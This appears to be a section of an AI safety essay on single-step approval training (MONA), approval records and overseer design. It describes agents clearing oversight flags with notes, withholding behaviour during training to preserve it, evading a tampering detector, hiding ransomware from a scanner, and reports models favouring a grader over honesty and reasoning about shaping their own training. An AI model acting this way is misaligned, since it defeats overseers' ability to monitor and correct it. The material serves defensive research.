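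To illustrate manipulation, Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The supervisor judges the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If the book contains propaganda in favour of AI, an accurate prediction will contain it too, and may persuade the supervisor to reward the first paragraph. A vaguer prediction would not have this effect, but it would not be good enough to supervise long projects. For example, to reward an agent for making the right bolts for a rocket, the supervisor has to foresee the rocket in detail. This is the most general form of the forecasting route, and it applies even to a supervisor who would never knowingly reward propaganda.

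Ngo was less worried about agents that learn to tamper with the training code. An agent is unlikely to stumble on such an action at random, so one that tampers probably already had that goal, and a short horizon does not address it. This argument is reasonable for code behind basic security but much weaker for an approval record, which an agent can clear by accident with a routine message. Ngo also granted that the two methods differ where an agent can tamper. Ordinary RL would lead it to seek out the states where tampering is rewarded, while a myopic agent would learn to tamper in those states without systematically seeking them, and the closing note is an example of the myopic case.

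Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied to Ngo at the time. Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but did not consider myopic thinking one of its main benefits. In Shah's view, the benefit is that small errors do less damage. A slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophic strategy optimal, since gaining power helps with almost any reward, but a slightly wrong approval signal is unlikely to do so because the overseer would have to approve the steps of the catastrophe. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points by driving in circles, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo answered that an overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to bring in more berries will teach the same power-seeking as a reward for berries. They traced their disagreement to whether people can judge actions in any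 way other than by estimating how good the consequences will be.

MONA's later experiments support Shah on one point, because ordinary RL led to hacks that single-step training with the same rewards did not. The experiments do not resolve Ngo's main concern, since the small models used gave no sign of having long-term goals to begin with.

### Where long-term goals could come from

*Non-myopia stories*, a blog post that collects arguments of this kind, illustrates Ngo's point with a programming agent. A human judge scores each new feature by guessing how many users it will bring to the company. The agent learns to make the same estimate and uses it to choose features. It then selects actions for their effect on the company months later, even though it was trained only to maximize its score on the current task.

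In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith similarly concludes that using short episodes to train for long-term optimisation, like training on long episodes, makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. This is directly relevant to MONA because its approval is far-sighted by design.

The blog post adds that a long-term goal may be easier to represent. An agent rewarded for the stamps it collects each day could learn the goal "collect stamps until 11:59 pm" or the goal "collect stamps", which needs no end time. The post also describes an agent that wants only blue stamps and loses reward by ignoring the others. If that agent came to care about the future, it might collect every colour during training to avoid being changed, which would raise its reward. Training could then favour the long-term goal because it produces good behaviour in the present. These are arguments about what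 could happen, and the post reports experimental evidence only for selection by an outer loop and for the related Q-learning result.

Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against an agent with goals of its own, although single-step training did remove an established camera-blocking habit in Camera Dropbox. That agent started out blocking the camera in every episode and lost approval each time, so every episode trained it against the habit. An agent that wrote closing notes to serve some goal of its own would also lose approval on each one, since work earns 1 and the note 0, so training would discourage the notes whatever the goal behind them. The experiment gives less reason to expect training to remove a habit that loses no approval, and no reason to expect it to remove a goal that stays hidden throughout training.

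### Models that track what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly measures reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this dependence because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developer.

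They therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They kept the claims out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The difference in their behaviour measures how much the grader's supposed preference matters.

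The models were checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 samples. A broader test used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. The models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose on average during the run, although the trend varied in strength between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the average changed comparatively little. If RL had made the models more suggestible in general, both averages would have risen,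 so it likely increased their attention to the grader in particular.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A model with this disposition has a motive to manage an approval record if it believes that its grader consults one, even if doing so never increased its reward in training. It could read in its instructions that closing notes clear the flag and act on that. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, and none of their reported results involves single-step training or an overseer who remembers earlier steps. Single-step training might produce just as much reward-seeking, since predicting the grader also helps with the current score. It is an open question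 whether such a model would pursue the next step's score or only the current one.

### GLM-5.3 and the next round of training

The model might also reason about training itself. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed this in GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, while reading transcripts of standard behavioural evaluations. The model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. The evaluations contained no mention of training or future models, and they had not tried to elicit the behaviour.

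In their examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers shared. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes it calling resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". The same forum post describes an Anthropic model that chose to match an answer key it expected to be wrong, and interprets this as an attempt to preserve its values. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests during RL. OpenAI found similar reasoning by the end of a capabilities-focused run. In some scenarios, the reasoning was so convoluted that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in training.

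These selected transcripts show that a current model can reason this way unprompted, but not how often it does so or how much the reasoning changes its behaviour. Like the o3 results, they don't come from single-step training with a remembering overseer.

MONA's theorem would not prevent an agent from withholding a behaviour during training to preserve it, because the theorem covers what training reinforces, not what a model may infer about training. Suppose an agent wants to keep the option of writing closing notes. During training, a note earns 0 and work earns 1, so every note the agent writes makes later notes less likely. An agent that understands this writes none until training is over. Single-step training then has no notes to discourage, the record contains only ordinary work, and raising the reward for a later report from 3 to 300 during training need not change the agent's behaviour.

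## What memory catches, what it costs and how to design it

An overseer can use an approval record as evidence about the current action, and can also discourage bad actions by threatening lower scores later. With single-step training, the record is still useful as evidence, but the threat has no effect because a later score doesn't change how strongly training reinforces an earlier action.

### Why threats need a far-sighted agent

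Research on contracts gives an idea of what an overseer loses without threats. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays an agent over many steps. The principal commits to a payment rule in advance and sees the situations that follow the agent's actions, but not the actions themselves. If the agent is far-sighted, a rule that depends on the whole history can earn the principal more than any rule that depends only on the current situation and the time.

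Suppose an agent can ask permission before opening a file, at a cost of 1, or skip asking at no cost. Both choices lead to the same situation the next day, when a paid job will leave the agent 3 better off. A principal with no memory has to pay at least 1 extra on the first day to make asking worthwhile. A principal with a memory can instead refuse to pay for the job if the agent skipped asking. Asking then earns the agent 3 − 1 = 2 over the two days and skipping earns 0, so a far-sighted agent asks and the principal never has to carry out the threat. A single-step agent skips because it counts only the first day, when asking earns −1 and skipping earns 0.

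Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, likewise note that punishing an action requires a policy with memory of it. They also cite an earlier result that, when a sender chooses what information to reveal to a receiver, even approximating the sender's best memoryless strategy is intractable unless the receiver is myopic.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, but Bollini and colleagues prove that the principal can replace the history with one number, which they call a promise. The promise is the total the agent can still expect to earn by following the principal's recommendations. In the permission example, it is 3 after asking and 0 after skipping. A rule that uses only the promise, the current situation and the time can do as well as any history-dependent rule. A single-step agent ignores promises because they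 consist entirely of later rewards.

Threats also require commitment, since the principal must be ready to withhold payment even when that no longer helps. Bollini and colleagues explain that related models without this commitment can use memoryless rules. An overseer who judges each action on its merits makes no such threat and uses the record only to predict the action's effects. This is the right use of memory with a single-step agent. The flag should lower the score for sending reports outside the company, because the earlier access makes those reports dangerous. Lowering the score for ordinary work as well would punish the agent without deterring it.

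### Harm that needs no second action

The record helps with the salary leak because the agent has to take another action to complete it, and the overseer can score that action. Some harmful sequences finish without any further action from the agent. Suppose that on Monday the agent creates a rule that emails the consultant every new file in a shared folder each night. The consultant has asked for regular updates, so the overseer gives this 2 points, compared with 1 for ordinary work. On Tuesday the payroll system saves its monthly salary table in the same folder, and the rule emails it to the consultant.

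A perfect record would help the overseer find the cause, but there is no Tuesday action to score, so only Monday's score can discourage the rule. If the overseer subtracts 10 times the probability of a leak, the rule scores less than ordinary work once that probability is above 10%. But an overseer who never thinks of the payroll system will still reinforce the rule. Memory doesn't improve safety in this case, because safety depends on the foresight in MONA's approval.

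### An allowance of one risky operation

Losing the deterrent can also make an agent less useful. Suppose a task has two steps, and the overseer allows one risky operation per task, such as changing a live database, but heavily penalises a second.

| Action | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| risky operation, if the allowance remains | 2 | 5 |
| ordinary work | 1 | 1 |

A single-step agent uses the allowance immediately because 2 points is more than 1, and finishes with 3. An agent that plans over both steps works first and finishes with 6. The record is accurate and there is no cheating, but the single-step agent ignores what it loses later by using the allowance now.

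The overseer can correct this by penalizing early use of the allowance. Using it now reduces the best possible score in the second step from 5 to 1, so the penalty should be 4. The risky operation then scores 2 − 4 = −2 in the first step, and the single-step agent waits. If the valuable opportunity arises only with probability *q*, the penalty should be 4*q*, and waiting is better when *q* is above 1/4.

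This charge gives the agent an incentive to preserve part of its record, so a developer should not try to remove every such incentive. But because the charge is a forecast of later approval, the agent can lower it by persuading the overseer that no better opportunity is coming. If the overseer also awarded 4 points for restoring the allowance, that would create another problem if a routine message could restore it. It is safer to charge for using up the allowance and give no automatic credit for restoring it.

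### Penalties that remember earlier effects

Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to stop agents causing unnecessary damage. One approach subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × (difference between the actual state and a baseline state)

The baseline is what would have happened without the agent's interference, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several baselines. The "inaction" baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode, so the penalty keeps counting the effects of earlier actions. The "stepwise" baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing.

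In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent receives a penalty at every step that the vase is intact. It therefore collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, which they call offsetting. This occurred with five of the eight measures of difference between states that they tried, and sometimes with a sixth. The stepwise baseline prevented it with all eight, because it penalises each change only once, so the agent has no later penalties to avoid by undoing the change.

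A Flagged record resembles the inaction baseline because it keeps lowering the agent's scores until something clears it. A one-time penalty for opening the files would resemble the stepwise baseline and would remove even a far-sighted agent's incentive to write a closing note. But if the penalty replaced the flag, the overseer would no longer have a warning when the agent sent its report.

The stepwise baseline also has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Researchers therefore predict what would happen if the agent did nothing further, and include this in the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this is still not enough. In their example, an agent opens the front door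 to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, which rewards closing the door but can bring back offsetting.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, separate good offsetting from bad. Closing the door is good because opening it was only a means to the task, while putting the vase back on the belt undoes the purpose of the task. One proposed solution is to keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done. They object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may lead the agent to ignore other harm in those states. Many tasks also have no clear finished state, and an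 agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

Deleting a local copy of the salary figures is like closing the door, and an overseer should encourage it. Writing a closing note changes only the record and leaves the figures where they are. A good reset rule has to distinguish between the two.

### Permanent flags

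The simplest solution is to have no reset. If the record stays Flagged for the rest of the episode, a closing note followed by a report earns 0 − 10γ, while two steps of work earn 1 + γ. Work is better for every discount factor and horizon. Selecting versions by total approval also stops favouring note-writers, since each note now earns 0 and brings no later benefit.

A far-sighted agent still has a reason to avoid being flagged, and a permanent flag strengthens that reason. Suppose an agent with ten steps must obtain the salary figures in the first step. It can open the files through the logged system for 4 points or copy the figures from an unlogged spreadsheet for 2.

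| Access in the first step | Rest of the episode | Total |
|---|---|---|
| logged, permanent flag | nine steps of work | 13 |
| logged, flag removable by a note | one note, eight reports | 28 |
| unlogged copy, no flag | nine reports | 29 |

Under ordinary RL, evading the logged system gains the agent 1 point if a note can remove the flag and 16 points if the flag is permanent. A single-step agent uses the logged system in both cases, because it compares only the 4 points from using it with the 2 from evading it. Permanent flags therefore suit single-step training much better than ordinary RL.

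*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of evasion in a simulated 3D world. The agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks stores the feedback it learns from, so the agent can change its own feedback by pushing a block. Moving one block affects only the next step's feedback, while moving the other affects all feedback from then on.

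One experiment used a detector trained to recognise tampering. The agent lost reward when the detector gave a warning, and the episode ended if the detector was more than 50% confident. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. An agent trained against it with ordinary RL learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without the detector ending the episode.

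Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. They imagine an agent that discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code at first, but ordinary RL may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code does not make the action look more useful to the overseer.

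Permanent flags also make false alarms permanent, so with the 1% error rate from the earlier example, most innocent agents would lose their permission to send reports within 100 steps. A developer can reduce this harm by letting a person correct mistaken flags.

### Resets and write access

A rule with a smaller downside clears the flag only when evidence from the environment shows that the danger has passed. In the salary example, the danger is that the agent still has the figures. The company could start a new session without the old transcript, then clear the flag once a separate program has checked that the agent saved no copies. Reports in the new session would then deserve their 3 points.

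Under ordinary RL, the agent would still have a reason to clear its record, but it would now have to get rid of the figures to do so, which is the good kind of offsetting. The rule fails if the check misses something, such as a summary the agent saved under a harmless-looking name. A far-sighted agent would have a reason to look for such gaps. Single-step training would not reward that search, although an agent might still save a summary because it helps with the current task.

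The developer can also prevent the agent from writing to the record directly. The file server can keep its log on a machine the agent cannot access, and the overseer can update the flag from that log instead of the agent's messages. The agent then cannot delete an entry or affect the flag by describing a step as "gathering background material". The overseer loses some useful context, because the log does not show that the manager asked for the figures.

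In the apple-collecting world, Uesato and colleagues tested what happens when feedback is completely out of the agent's reach. An ordinary RL agent that learned from the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes and collected an average reward of 1.0. A similar agent that received its rewards directly, without using the blocks, tampered in 6% of episodes and averaged 14.8. The 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by doing so. Protecting the feedback clearly works where it is possible, but Uesato and colleagues doubt that developers can always keep it out of reach of a sufficiently general agent.

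The agent can still influence a write-protected record through its actions, because the record exists to reflect them. For example, it can choose the unlogged spreadsheet.

### Showing or hiding the record

It may seem safer to hide the record so that the agent cannot manage it. But a single-step agent needs to know the record to respond to it. Suppose the record is Flagged in a fraction *f* of the situations where the agent might send a report, and the agent cannot tell which ones. The average score for a report is then

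3(1 − *f*) − 10*f* = 3 − 13*f*

This is more than the 1 point for ordinary work when *f* is below 2/13, or about 15%. If 10% of the records are Flagged, the agent learns to send every report, including all the leaks. If 20% are Flagged, it learns to send none and earns 1 point per step. In that second case, an agent that could see the record would send only the safe reports and earn an average of 2.6 points per step.

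Hiding the record also doesn't stop an agent that plans ahead from writing notes to clear it. Suppose 20% of records are Flagged, notes can clear them, and the agent plans over two steps without discounting. A note followed by a report earns 3 whatever the record was, while two steps of work earn 2 and two reports earn 0.8 on average. The agent therefore writes a note in case its record is Flagged, even when the record is already Clear.

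A language-model agent can usually infer the flag from its transcript, so hiding the flag conceals little. Showing the record is better with single-step training. It also helps the learning algorithm compare actions taken with the same record, which prevents the averaging error that led some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents to cooperate.

### Larger steps

A developer can restore some deterrence by making each step larger. If opening the files and sending the report form a single step, the overseer can give the whole sequence −10. Training then discourages both actions because they share a score. Punishment within the same round also deterred the short-run players in Fudenberg and colleagues' games.

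This works only if the overseer recognises the leak. An overseer who adds up the old scores gives 3 to a step containing a closing note and a report, but 2 to a step containing two pieces of work. This recreates the two-step incentive inside a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the choice of step size as closely related to the choice of optimisation horizon.

They advise making each step too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable damage. A weak agent can therefore have long steps, but nobody yet knows how short a very capable agent's steps would have to be.

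They also suspect that one long step is easier to evaluate than several short ones of the same total length, because the agent cannot adjust its plan to what happens along the way. If they are right, a developer should merge actions that the agent writes out in full beforehand, such as the commands in a script, where the agent cannot react if the second command produces an unexpected result.

### Blocking an action

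An overseer can also block a dangerous action, a method known as shielding. A shield on outgoing email could hold back any message from an agent with a Flagged record. This prevents the leak during training, when the agent still tries actions at random, whereas a score of −10 comes only after the figures have left. The shield can also stop the nightly forwarding rule if it checks automatic messages as well as the agent's own. Memory then helps in a case where scoring the agent's later actions could not.

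Blocking does not remove the incentive to clear the record. The shield relies on that record, so a report sent after a closing note still goes through and earns 3. A planner therefore gains as much as before by writing the note.

The developer must also decide how to score a blocked action. If the system substitutes ordinary work and gives the agent the usual 1 point, proposing a leak earns as much as proposing work. The agent then never learns to avoid leaks, and will attempt them if somebody later removes the shield. It is better to block the action and give the proposal a low score.

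Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related method, in which an agent that manages a data centre can choose any settings within a safe range but none outside it. They consider this sensible where developers know which actions are dangerous and the agent has few ways to reach any particular result. An office agent has many ways to reach the same result. For example, it could send salary figures outside the company in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation.

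### Decoupled approval

The remaining problem is that an action can change the record, or some other part of the scoring process, just before the overseer scores that action. Uesato and colleagues first describe a direct solution, in which a person scores a description of each action before the agent carries it out, so the action cannot affect its own score. They consider this impractical because someone has to respond before every step.

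Their alternative, decoupled approval, has the agent choose two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and sends the other to the overseer as a query. Training reinforces only the queried action, using the overseer's score.

Suppose work deserves a score of 1, and pressing a certain button deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The agent chooses each action half the time. In ordinary approval training, work scores 1 and the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the agent has pressed the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so the button adds an average of 5 to the score for either action. Queries about work average 1 + 5 = 6 and queries about the button average 0 + 5 = 5, so training reinforces work.

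In general, if tampering adds an amount *c* to the deserved score of every possible query, then

average score of a query = deserved score + average of *c*

The agent chose the query independently of the action it carried out, so the average of *c* is the same for every query, and tampering does not change the advantages on average. The next table gives results from the apple-collecting world, where an episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

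| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Single-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Single-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO and PPO, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. With one such method, decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as in the agent with nothing to gain from it. The single-step agents without decoupling tampered when their usual route to the apples took them near the blocks, but they did not seek the blocks out. This agrees with MONA's control-incentive theorem, and it is some of the best evidence on the subject because the agents could make lasting changes to their stored feedback. However, the approval came from a network trained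 on the true rewards, so it was unusually accurate, and each result averages only two training runs.

Decoupled approval protects an approval record less completely, because a closing note does not change every score equally. It raises the score for a report from −10 to 3 and leaves the score for work at 1. Suppose the record is Flagged and the overseer updates it before scoring the query. If the agent carries out a note with probability *q*, a query about a report scores 13*q* − 10 on average. This is higher than the score for work only when *q* is above 11/13, or about 85%, so an occasional note does no harm. Scoring the query against the record from before the step would remove this effect.

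Actions that raise the score only for queries about themselves, which Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing", are a harder case. For example, an agent might write a note that persuades the overseer that such notes are valuable. The researchers suspect that decoupling would still help if the agent rarely chose these actions, but they have not proved it.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to judge actions nobody carried out and cannot look at their immediate results. It does not make outcome-based approval safe either. In the loan experiment, the agents learned to influence the frozen reader, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

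### Choosing a combination

A reasonable design for the office agent combines exact single-step updates with a visible flag based on the server's log. If the flag was set before or during a step that sends an outside report, the overseer gives the step a low score and a shield holds the report back. Only a checked new session clears the flag. Monday's score includes a deduction for any useful permission the agent gives up by opening the files. This design still depends on the log covering the right files and on the overseer foreseeing harm that needs no second action. It also can't prevent the company from selecting agents by total approval or retraining the overseer on unchecked transcripts.

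| Design | Main gain | Main cost | Route it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent flag | No later action can restore high scores | False alarms last, and planners gain more by evading the flag | Clearing the record, at any horizon or under selection |
| Reset on environment evidence | The agent can return to full duties | Someone must check for hidden copies | Clearing the record with a message |
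| Record the agent cannot write | The agent cannot delete or reword entries | The overseer loses context, and unlogged actions go unseen | Direct tampering with the record |
| Visible record | The agent can respond correctly to each record | A planner can see what to manage | Errors from averaging over different records |
| Charge at the time of the action | Deters a single-step agent | Requires an accurate forecast, which the agent may influence | None; it restores a useful incentive |
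| Larger steps | Early actions share the score for the result | Each step is harder to judge | Hacks that fit inside one step, if the overseer recognises them |
| Blocking | Stops harm before it happens, including from automatic processes | The developer must know which actions are dangerous | None; it limits the damage |
| Decoupled approval | An action has little effect on its own score | The overseer judges actions nobody carried out | Tampering just before the score, if it affects all queries equally |
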